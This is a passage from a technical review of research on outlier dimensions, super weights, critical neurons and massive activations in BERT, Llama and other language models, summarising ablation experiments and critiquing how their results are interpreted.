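| Largest scales and their partners | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest biases and their partners | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Outlier dimensions | 3.32 (only 308), 2.44 (only 381) | 4.53 |

They concluded that both size and a consistent position matter. The gap is clear with 48 parameters, but with 24, disabling the largest biases does almost as much damage as disabling dimension 308 and far more than disabling dimension 381. The comparison is also confounded because the groups overlap. Dimension 308 has the largest scale in four layers and the largest bias in several, so choosing by size must have picked up some of the outlier parameters, though it would have missed the very small scales of dimension 381.

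The stronger evidence that position matters comes from disabling the outliers in only some of the layers. Disabling them in the first or last layer alone had little or no effect. Disabling them in the last two layers together raised the loss to 2.67, and it kept rising as earlier layers were added. Because later layers write to the same position, they can apparently make up for a value missing from one layer's output, but not for one missing from every layer's output.

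### The weaker effect in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a pre-norm model, so disabling a LayerNorm dimension would leave that dimension in the residual stream. Kovaleva and colleagues therefore zeroed the feed-forward output weights and biases that feed one dimension of the stream, in every layer of a 770-million-parameter GPT-2. This removed about 185,000 parameters, compared with 24 in BERT-base, yet the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. Disabling six dimensions at once raised the perplexity by a factor of more than 300, or about 5.7 in loss.

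They suggest that GPT-2 is more robust because it is larger. The BERT-large result casts some doubt on this, since BERT-large is three times the size of BERT-base and its loss rose even more when all its outliers were disabled. The way GPT-2 was modified may be part of the reason. The change stops the feed-forward blocks from writing to the dimension, but the embeddings and attention blocks can still write to it, whereas the LayerNorm edit in BERT erases everything written to the dimension at the end of each layer. The two results therefore can't show how much more robust one design is than the other.

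### How the outliers develop

Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium from scratch and saved it every 2,000 steps to watch the outliers form. One of its 512 dimensions began to diverge from the rest after about 50,000 steps, around when the model's loss began to fall. Puccetti and colleagues note that the warm-up, in which the learning rate gradually rises, ended at the same point, so the timing doesn't show that the outlier caused the improvement.

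They also followed a full-size BERT through a longer pretraining run by fine-tuning its published checkpoints on MultiNLI. Removing dimension 218, the more important of its two outliers, began to reduce accuracy after about 80,000 pretraining steps. The drop grew until about one million steps and then fluctuated, and the ablated model slowly recovered some accuracy.

Chance in training seems to determine which dimensions become outliers. This model's outliers were dimensions 218 and 674, not 308 and 381, and Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published versions of BERT-base had outliers in different dimensions and with different signs. An outlier's dimension number therefore applies only to one set of weights.

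### Why most pairs of words look alike

The outlier dimensions also distort cosine similarity, which researchers often use to compare a language model's vectors for two words. Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, and one large shared entry can dominate it. For example, the vectors (1, −1, 20) and (−1, 1, 20) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but without the last entry it is −1, because the shortened vectors point in opposite directions.

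Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each dimension $i$ adds to the similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In layer 11 of BERT, randomly chosen pairs of tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, and one dimension contributed 88% of it. Similarities calculated from the other 767 dimensions explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones, so the original similarities mostly reflected that one dimension. In XLNet, one dimension contributed more than 99% of the average similarity, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa also had a few dominant dimensions.

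Kovaleva and colleagues found unusually large values at the outlier positions for up to 95% of tokens, and the vectors were spread much more evenly once they removed the outliers. Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed one dimension at a time in one of the last four layers and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity didn't dominate the predictions to the same degree, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. Zeroing a dimension in one layer is a gentler test than disabling it in every layer, but the result still shows that large values alone are poor evidence of an essential function.

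### Do the dimensions track word frequency?

Puccetti and colleagues proposed that the outliers arise because a few tokens are extremely common in text and most are rare. They passed Wikipedia text through BERT-base and compared each token's value at the outlier dimensions with how often the token occurs in the pretraining data. The correlation reached about 0.5 in some layers and was much lower for random dimensions.

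Frequency may explain what dimension 381 does, since its correlation with frequency is strongest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling it also does the most damage. Dimension 308 correlates strongly with frequency in the early layers, but disabling it does the most damage in the late ones, so it must matter for a different reason, at least in those layers. RoBERTa also has one outlier of each kind.

Disabling the outliers also shifted BERT's predictions towards common tokens and away from rare ones. This suggests that these dimensions normally make common tokens less likely, but results from newer models suggest the opposite. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied dimensions with extreme values in the last layer of eight larger models. Pythia-12B had 36 of them. Zeroing them lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0%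 to 34.3% and made it predict a wider variety of tokens, including more rare ones. When they kept only those 36 and zeroed the rest, the model predicted "the" for about 31% of the texts, more often than any other token.

In that model, the 36 dimensions acted like a constant bonus for common words, and the other 5,084 had to outweigh it whenever a rarer word fitted better. Five of the eight models behaved like this, while zeroing the dimensions in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Macocco and colleagues chose dimensions by their values in the last layer, and most of these weren't outliers in earlier layers, so the same name probably refers to different mechanisms.

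To test whether frequency causes outliers, Puccetti and colleagues pretrained three BERT-medium models from the same starting weights. For the first, they put a separator token after every sentence. For the second, they put one only at the end of each 256-token sequence, which made separators about ten times rarer. For the third, they kept a separator after every sentence but replaced about half the occurrences of common words with random rare words.

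| Training data | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | After disabling the most damaging outlier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| Far fewer separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Separators kept, common words partly replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The third model has no seriously damaging outlier, which supports the idea that common words help create them. But replacing so many words also garbles the text, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that the model may depend less on outliers simply because it is worse. The second model's result is hard to explain by separators alone, because they were much rarer in its training data, yet it relied on its outlier more than the first model did. Each model was also trained only once, and outliers vary from run to run.

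Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. Disabling two dimensions in a vision transformer lowered its accuracy at sorting images into 100 classes from 92.5% to 84.9%, while transformers for protein sequences and audio showed no such effect. Puccetti and colleagues attribute the difference to the tiny vocabularies of the protein and audio models. But images have no vocabulary of words, so vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation.

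### Heads that need somewhere to look

Many of BERT's attention heads put most of their attention on separators and punctuation, whatever word they are processing. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outlier dimensions, this pattern largely disappeared. In the intact model, tokens with large values in those dimensions tended to attract more attention in most layers. A plausible explanation is that the outliers mark certain tokens for heads to attend to, and that many heads misdirect their attention without the mark.

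*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) explains why a head would attend to an uninformative token. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to contribute. In that case it attends to a separator or comma whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Concentrating nearly all the attention on one token requires very large differences between attention scores, and the previous layer's feed-forward block has to write extreme values to produce them despite LayerNorm. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, more than 97% of the extreme values in the late feed-forward outputs occurred at separators, full stops and commas.

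If this is right, a model that can switch its heads off shouldn't need such extreme values. Bondarenko and colleagues pretrained BERT-base from scratch with a change to its attention weights. They stretched the weights slightly below zero and then cut off the negative part, so any weight under about 0.03 became exactly zero. The largest value in the attention outputs fell from 735 to about 21, and perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.39. Giving each head a gate that could close worked nearly as well.

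This experiment is the best evidence that a BERT trained without large outliers can do as well as one with them. But it measured extreme values in the stream, not the effect of zeroing LayerNorm parameters, so the new models might still depend on a few dimensions. The change to the attention weights also made a small OPT model somewhat worse, though adding gates improved that model.

### The Fisher information of LayerNorm

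Another possible explanation is that LayerNorm parameters are simply more influential than others. ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, measured this with Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the correct answer $y_j$ with respect to a parameter $\omega_i$:

$$F(\omega_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y_j \mid x_j;\omega)}{\partial \omega_i}\right)^2$$

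A high value means that a small change to the parameter would shift the model's answers a lot. In BERT-large, the output LayerNorm had the highest average value per parameter of any component, followed by the LayerNorm after the attention block.

ValizadehAslani and Liang then fine-tuned only the output LayerNorms and a small output layer, a total of 51,202 parameters, or 0.015% of the model. Accuracy on the MultiNLI test set was 83.1%, compared with 84.9% for full fine-tuning and 81.1% for fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen parameters. On RTE, a smaller task of the same kind, the scores were 68.2%, 70.6% and 56.2%, respectively.

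These parameters are clearly an efficient place to adjust a model. A weight in a matrix connects one input to one output, while a LayerNorm scale controls a whole dimension, which thousands of weights then multiply. But this doesn't explain the outliers, since every dimension has a scale and a bias in the output LayerNorm, and zeroing them for random dimensions barely changes the loss. The ranking averages over all 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large, so it doesn't single out the few that matter. Like the gradient-based scores for single weights, Fisher information is reliable only for very small changes. For instance, ValizadehAslani and Liang found more of it in the last layers, yet disabling the outliers in the last layer alone has almost no effect.

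### Large values that LayerNorm shrinks or amplifies

Puzzlingly, one part of a layer often creates a large outlier value and the next part removes it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Feed-Forward Blocks Analyzing in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps*, found that BERT's feed-forward blocks write very large values to a few dimensions, where the LayerNorm that follows tends to have small scales. In the layers where the feed-forward block had the most influence, the correlation between the size of its output and the LayerNorm scale was between −0.45 and −0.78. They suspect that the large values act as a flag for changing how a token draws on its context, and that LayerNorm usually cancels the change.

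Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, found that LayerNorm's scale makes BERT's outliers larger, with dimension 308 as their main example. This seems to contradict Kobayashi and colleagues, but the scales that Kovaleva and colleagues published largely reconcile the two findings. Dimension 381 has a small scale in every layer, so LayerNorm shrinks it, as Kobayashi and colleagues would expect. Dimension 308 has the largest scale in layers 8 to 11, so LayerNorm amplifies it there, including in layers 10 and 11, where disabling it does the most damage.

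A network might create a large value only to shrink it because the value affects the normalisation step. LayerNorm divides every entry by the standard deviation of the whole vector, so one huge entry makes all the others smaller. Suppose 767 entries have a typical size of 1 and the last one is 30. The standard deviation is then about 1.47, compared with about 1 without the last entry. Removing that entry makes the others 47% larger after the division, even if no later layer uses it.

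Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found signs of such rescaling in current pre-norm models. In one model, dimension 304 had a large value for nearly every token, but its normalisation scale went as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most other dimensions. The small scale nearly removed the dimension from the blocks' input, but its value still increased the number by which normalisation divides every dimension. When they capped all values in the residual stream at 100 while training a model with 2 billion parameters, training failed. When they added gates that could rescale the other dimensions directly, the largest value fell from about 6,000 to 430, and the final loss improved slightly, from 1.964 to 1.951.

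No one has shown that BERT's outliers work the same way, and the zeroing experiment can't show whether they do. LayerNorm applies the zeroed scale and bias after its division, so a large feed-forward output still shrinks the other dimensions in that step. Zeroing removes only the value that the layer passes on. The next attention block then loses a signal that may affect where its heads attend, and the next LayerNorm divides by a different number, which changes every dimension. Zeroing the outlier while keeping the next LayerNorm's original divisor would separate the two effects.

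The original experiments also don't show how much of the damage comes from losing information. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the scale and the bias together, which removes both the part of the value that varies between tokens and the constant part. Zeroing only the scale would have left the constant part, much like mean ablation. If the model had then worked normally, it would mean that BERT depends on a large value in that dimension but doesn't use it to distinguish tokens.

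## Removing a single weight from Llama-7B and other language models

Kovaleva and colleagues broke BERT-base by zeroing 48 parameters, but Yu and colleagues did more damage to Llama-7B by zeroing a single weight, which they call a super weight. It is one of about 45 million weights in the down-projection matrix of the third layer, and the model has 32 such matrices. Testing every weight was impractical, so they searched for it by examining the values that pass through the network on a single prompt.

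### Finding the weight with one prompt

For token $i$ and dimension $j$ of the residual stream, the output of the down-projection matrix $W$ is

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik}\,W_{jk}$$

where $X_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of the feed-forward block's intermediate vector. In Llama-7B the sum has 11,008 terms, most of them small. But if one entry and the weight that multiplies it are both far larger than usual, their product makes up nearly the whole sum. For example, an entry of 400 times a weight of 2 gives 800. If the other 11,007 terms add up to 3, the output is 803, and almost all of it comes from one weight.

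A super weight should therefore coincide with a spike in the matrix's input and another in its output. Yu and colleagues recorded the largest input and output values in every layer. In Llama-7B, both spiked in the third layer, the input at entry 7003 and the output at entry 3968, which points to the weight in row 3968 and column 7003. After finding one super weight, they zeroed it and searched again, repeating this until the largest values had mostly disappeared. The output spike is a massive activation, and zeroing the weight shrank it by 75%, so the weight produces most of it.

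Ranking the intermediate entries by size alone also finds the ones that feed super weights. *House of Cards* (2024) lists the largest entries in many models, and in Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, the top entry is the one that feeds a super weight.

The search only produces candidates, and one still has to zero each weight and measure the damage to find out whether it is essential. Wesel (2025), in the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, applied the search to other models and found that some spikes appeared with one demonstration prompt but disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts. Even a spike that always appears may not indicate an essential weight. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B, a small open model. Nine weights produced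 the largest spikes on every passage, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for that model.

### What Llama-7B loses

Yu and colleagues compared removing the super weight with removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

| Change to Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tests (%) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
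| None | 70.11 | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 largest other weights zeroed | 69.22 | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14 | 1,211 | 764 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 50.09 | 721 | 476 |

The damaged model did slightly better than guessing, which would average about 29% across all seven tests. It could still pick the right answer from a list somewhat more often than chance, scoring 39.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options. But it could rarely produce the right word itself. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

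To test whether the massive activation explains the damage, Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight but restored the large value where it first appears, and the residual stream carried it to the later layers. About 42% of the lost accuracy returned (last row of the table). The weight also multiplies entry 7003 for every other token, and restoring one large value doesn't undo those changes, which may be why the recovery is partial.

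The figure of 42% is probably too high. On two of the seven tests, the restored model's published scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which is odd for a model that regained only 17% of its lost accuracy on LAMBADA. Without those two tests, the figure drops to about 31%. Perplexity recovered even less. It fell from 1,211 to 721, which corresponds to a drop in loss from 7.10 to 6.58. The intact model's loss is 1.74, so only about a tenth of the increase in loss was reversed.

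### More probability for common words

Removing the super weight also makes the model more likely to predict stopwords, which are very common words and punctuation marks with little meaning of their own. Across 500 LAMBADA prompts, "the" became about twice as likely, a full stop about five times as likely and a comma about ten times as likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

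Super weights may suppress stopwords, as Yu and colleagues conclude, but a model that can no longer use its context would also fall back on common words because they are the safest guess. Disabling BERT's outlier dimensions had a similar effect. One could separate the two explanations by damaging the model equally badly in some other way and checking whether the probability of stopwords rises as much.

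Making the super weight larger had little effect. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors of up to 3 and found that some amplification slightly improved average accuracy in several models. In Llama-7B, for example, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 74.1% on LAMBADA but fell from 56.9% to 56.8% on HellaSwag. They tried many factors on the same tests, so one was likely to score slightly higher by chance.

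### The replication

Yu and colleagues published the positions of super weights in nine models. Most have between one and three, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has six. All are in down-projection matrices, mostly in the first few layers, although OLMo-7B has one in layer 24 of 32. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions didn't change their positions.

When a model has several super weights, they tend to feed the same dimension of the residual stream. All three in Llama-30B feed dimension 5633, and all four in OLMo-7B feed dimension 269. This suggests that the models depend on a large value in that dimension, and that the weights matter largely because they produce it.

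In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues reported that zeroing weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had identified broke all five models they tried this on. Winogrande asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, compared with about 25% on ARC-Easy.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | ARC-Easy (%) | Winogrande (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
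| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 | 61.6 → 49.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 | 67.5 → 62.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 | 73.5 → 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 | 75.3 → 49.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 | 73.9 → 48.2 |

OLMo-7B is the exception, because it still answered 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly even though its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold. The test compares the perplexity of four given answers, and the right answer can still have the lowest even if all four perplexities are enormous. Accuracy alone would therefore not reveal the damage to OLMo-7B.

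### Why the largest weights are the wrong ones to test

Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each of five models: versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2%, and accuracy stayed within half a point.

Comparing Qwen2.5-1.5B with OLMo-1B gives good evidence that a weight's magnitude is a poor guide to its importance. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B have a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet only OLMo-1B collapsed. Ranking weights by magnitude, as magnitude pruning does, ignores how large each weight's input is.

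But the test can't show that the five models lack super weights. It didn't involve searching for weights with large inputs, so it could easily have missed a super weight. The same rule could miss the super weight in Llama-7B, where some other weights are larger. Subramanian and colleagues say that the super weight effect doesn't apply to all language models, which is a stronger claim than this experiment supports. Searching the same five models for activation spikes would be a fairer test.

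Wesel did run such a search, on mixture-of-experts models. These models replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) had traced the massive activation in Qwen3-30B-A3B to three experts, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Wesel found one super weight in each expert, and zeroing the three weights made the model write gibberish.

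Three other mixture-of-experts models also had spikes, but they kept writing coherent text after Wesel zeroed the candidate weights. This is better evidence that some models lack super weights than zeroing the largest weights is, though it isn't conclusive. The spikes remained after the candidate weights were zeroed, so they may come from weights outside the down-projection matrices, which the search doesn't cover. Wesel suspects that Qwen3 differs because its training lets experts specialise more, but hasn't tested this.

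### Important weights can be hard to train

If a few weights have so much influence, they might seem an efficient place to adjust a model. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with OLMo-1B. They trained small sets of weights on ARC-Easy questions, kept everything else fixed, and measured accuracy on other questions from the same test:

| What they trained | Number of parameters | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
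| Nothing | 0 | 60.7 |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.3 |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3 |
| "Super weights" and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.6 |
| Random weights in the down-projection matrices | 4,096 | 64.2 |
| Low-rank update of the down-projection matrices | 1.3 million | 68.8 |

Training only the supposedly important "super weights" in OLMo-1B reduced the model to guessing, while training the same number of random weights improved it, though the researchers ran this random control once. LoRA, a widely used low-rank update, worked best. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, so training just the thin matrices changes all the weights together. OLMo-7B's accuracy also fell, from 73.3% to about 26%, when only its super weights were trained, but the researchers didn't repeat the random control on that model.

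The table puts "super weights" in quotation marks because Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 4,096 must be something else. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* is also inconsistent about how the 4,096 were chosen. Its methods section describes ranking weights by magnitude, but its discussion of limitations says the training runs used positions found from activation spikes. The results therefore apply to a large group of weights that stand out by one of these measures, and this group may include the real super weights.

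The collapse may have happened because super weights multiply very large inputs. Changing a weight by 0.001 shifts the output by 0.001 if its input is 1, but by 0.5 if its input is 500, so a step that is harmless for an ordinary weight could wreck the model when applied to a super weight. The paper's own theory is harder to follow, because it describes the updates to these weights as runaway in one part and as kept unusually small by the optimiser in another. All the runs used the same learning rate, so a much smaller one might have prevented the collapse.

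The contrast with random weights is useful despite these caveats. Zeroing a weight measures how much the rest of the network depends on its current value, not how much the model would gain if that value changed. A weight that the rest of the network depends on heavily may be one of the worst to adjust alone.

### Repairing the damage by another route

The damage from losing a super weight may be fairly easy to repair, but the evidence is one forum report on one model and needs replication. An independent researcher zeroed one of OLMo-1B's two super weights, and perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884. The damaged model answered that Tokyo was in the ocean and then began repeating "the".

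The researcher then froze the whole model and trained only a correction to the row of the down-projection matrix that had contained the weight. If $j$ is that row, the repaired matrix is

$$W' = W_{\text{damaged}} + e_j\,\delta^\top$$

where $\delta$ holds 8,192 trainable numbers and $e_j$ is a vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Training lasted 400 steps on a laptop and pushed the damaged model's output probabilities towards those of the intact one. Perplexity fell to 25.2. In terms of loss, the damage was an increase from 2.86 to 7.97, and the repair brought it back down to 3.23, which is a recovery of about 93%.

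The correction was spread over tens of entries rather than restoring the missing weight, and keeping only the 16 largest entries made the repair considerably worse. The correction also pointed in a very different direction from the original row, with a cosine similarity of about 0.13, and its norm was nearly three times as large.

So OLMo-1B can apparently work without this weight, but it may still depend on what the weight produced. The correction can only change what the block writes to one dimension of the residual stream, and it may have rebuilt a similar large value there from other intermediate entries. Measuring that dimension before and after the correction would show whether it did.

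The repair trained 8,192 weights, as many as the largest set of "super weights" that Subramanian and colleagues trained without success, so the number of weights can't explain why only the repair worked. The repair had an easier goal, because it only had to restore behaviour that the rest of the network already supported, and all of its changes fed a single dimension.

### Sets of critical neurons

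In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for small groups of neurons that a model can't do without. They use "neuron" for any entry in the output of a model component. Masking an entry in a down-projection's output has the same effect as zeroing a row of the matrix, so it removes thousands of weights at once.

To rank the neurons, they added random noise to the token vectors of a short text 100 times and measured how much each neuron's value $A_s$ changed:

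$$\mathrm{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|A_s^{\text{clean}} - A_{i,s}^{\text{noisy}}\right|$$

They then masked neurons in order of this score until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons, most of them in down-projection matrices near the beginning or end of the model. The table shows some of the results on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
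|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | $6 \times 10^{21}$ |

Larger models weren't consistently harder to break. However, "collapse" covers very different amounts of damage, and the number of neurons needed to cause it depends on the threshold. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise, three neurons were still enough for Gemma-7B, but even 1,000 weren't enough for Qwen2.5-32B.

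The most interesting result concerns combinations. In two small Llama models, they masked every possible subset of the four critical neurons. The table gives the highest perplexity for each number of neurons:

| Critical neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Any three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,586,000 | 387,000 |

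In Llama-3.2-1B, masking any three of the four neurons raises the loss by at most 0.33, but masking all four raises it by 11.4. This is an extreme version of the interactions between layers, where removing two groups together did more damage than expected from removing each separately. Someone who tested these neurons one at a time would have concluded that all four were dispensable.

*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removed the dimension with the largest values from two models. LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right, began repeating itself endlessly, but Llama-3.1-8B lost only a little accuracy on a small set of maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B had also still worked without its two largest down-projection weights. But Qin and colleagues raised the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B,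 from 17.6 to about 281,000 by masking only three neurons. Llama-3.1-8B may well depend on a similar small set, even if no single neuron in it is essential.

Qin and colleagues also scaled the critical neurons' values instead of removing them. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the values of all seven raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. Reducing them to 30% raised it to 2,194, and masking them raised it to 3.9 million. Reversing their signs raised it only to 25.8, so the size of these values apparently matters much more than their sign. One possible reason is that RMSNorm squares every value before averaging, so a large value shrinks the other dimensions by the same factor whether it is positive or negative.

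They argue that the critical neurons aren't merely outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same with more precise arithmetic. This result rules out rounding errors as the cause, but the model could still depend on unusually large values. Their score may even favour neurons with large values, since noise can change a value of 1,000 by far more than a value of 1.

After masking, three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks, including one with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. The models had to write their answers in a set format, and incoherent text counted as wrong, so the scores show that the models could no longer write usable answers, but not whether they retained any knowledge.

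### Five neurons in one model, over a thousand in another

The number of critical neurons can also depend heavily on how researchers rank them. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both describe images using a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each of ten kinds of object, the researchers masked more and more neurons until perplexity jumped at least tenfold in one step and the description no longer fitted the image.

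In the gate matrices of LLaVA's language model, masking the same five neurons was enough for every kind of object. Three were in layer 1 and two were in layer 30 of 32. InstructBLIP required masking between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons. In the down-projection matrices, LLaVA required masking 4 neurons and InstructBLIP between 1,000 and 14,400. Masking the same number of random neurons had almost no effect on either model.

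It would be tempting to conclude that InstructBLIP is hundreds of times more robust. But Lu and colleagues ranked the neurons differently in the two models. Their score for a neuron with value $a$ is

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\right|^{\alpha}|a|\right]$$

and they set $\alpha$ to 0 for LLaVA and 1 for InstructBLIP. In LLaVA the score is therefore just the average size of the value, which is a good way to find massive activations. In InstructBLIP the gradient also counts, so a neuron with a huge value can rank low if the loss barely responds to small changes in it. They also masked 100 neurons at a time in InstructBLIP, and acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

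Another reason to doubt the high count is that InstructBLIP's language model, Vicuna-7B, is a fine-tuned version of the original Llama-7B, which collapses after losing one weight. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning leaves super weights in place, so a different ranking might find a far smaller critical set in InstructBLIP too.

Both models depended much less on individual neurons in the parts that process images. Lu and colleagues had to mask 17% to 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder before its descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and perplexity rose at most about fourfold. In InstructBLIP's vision encoder, they had to mask 8% to 26%. The component that passes image information to InstructBLIP's language model failed after losing 0.3% to 1.6% of its neurons, but even then perplexity only doubled or tripled.

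## Massive activations and attention sinks: what the critical weights produce

The weight whose removal breaks Llama-7B produces most of one enormous value in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found such values in many language models and named them massive activations. They define these as values larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median value in the same layer. When Llama-2-7B processes a short sentence, the residual stream after a middle layer holds about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the largest is about 2,600.

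The four values occupy dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B, massive activations appear only at the first token. In Mixtral, they also appear at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". BERT's outlier dimensions, by contrast, are large for most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found ten dimensions in Llama-2-7B that are fairly large across many tokens, and neither 1415 nor 2533 was among them.

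### How the values enter and leave the stream

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations block by block through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-2-7B, which has 64 blocks, two per layer, the values at the first token look ordinary through block 3. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, then adds huge values to a few dimensions.

These values persist through the middle blocks because a pre-norm model never rescales the residual stream itself, and those blocks add amounts that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, block 62 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the totals to normal. The same happens in Qwen3-8B, where the feed-forward block of layer 7 writes the values and those of layers 35 and 36 cancel them.

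In Llama-2-7B, the block that writes the massive activations also contains the model's super weight. Apple's *The Super Weight* page lists this weight in the second layer's down-projection matrix, at row 2533 and column 7890. Row 2533 feeds one of the two dimensions where the massive activations occur.

### The quadratic amplifier

A feed-forward block can produce such large numbers from a moderate input because it multiplies two functions of that input together. Let $h$ be the normalised input for one token, $g_i$ and $u_i$ the $i$-th rows of the gate and up matrices, and $D_{ki}$ the down-projection weight from intermediate entry $i$ to dimension $k$. The output in dimension $k$ is

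$$y_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i^\top h)\,(u_i^\top h)$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B's amplifying block, SiLU barely changes the gate values of the affected tokens. Dropping it gives

$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i^\top h)(u_i^\top h) = h^\top S_k h$$

where $S_k$ is the symmetric part of $\sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular directions $s_m$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, and $h^\top S_k h$ equals the sum of $\lambda_m (s_m^\top h)^2$. For the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, so

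$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2$$

RMSNorm gives $h$ a squared length of $d$, the number of dimensions, if one folds its learned scales into the next matrices. The projection $s^\top h$ is therefore $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and the output is

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,d\,\cos^2\theta$$

The paper's last line reads $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which omits the square. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096 for a vector pointing in a random direction, which gives an output of about $\lambda_k$. A token with a cosine of 0.5 has an output of $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$. Without the square, that token's output would be only about 32 times that of the random vector.

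The formula also helps explain why a single weight can have such a large effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the affected dimensions have a few unusually large down-projection weights, and that the matching gate and up rows point in almost the same direction. If both rows point along $s$, the term for entry $i$ is $D_{ki}\lVert g_i\rVert\lVert u_i\rVert (s^\top h)^2$. The eigenvalue is then roughly proportional to $D_{ki}$, so zeroing that weight removes most of the amplification in its dimension.

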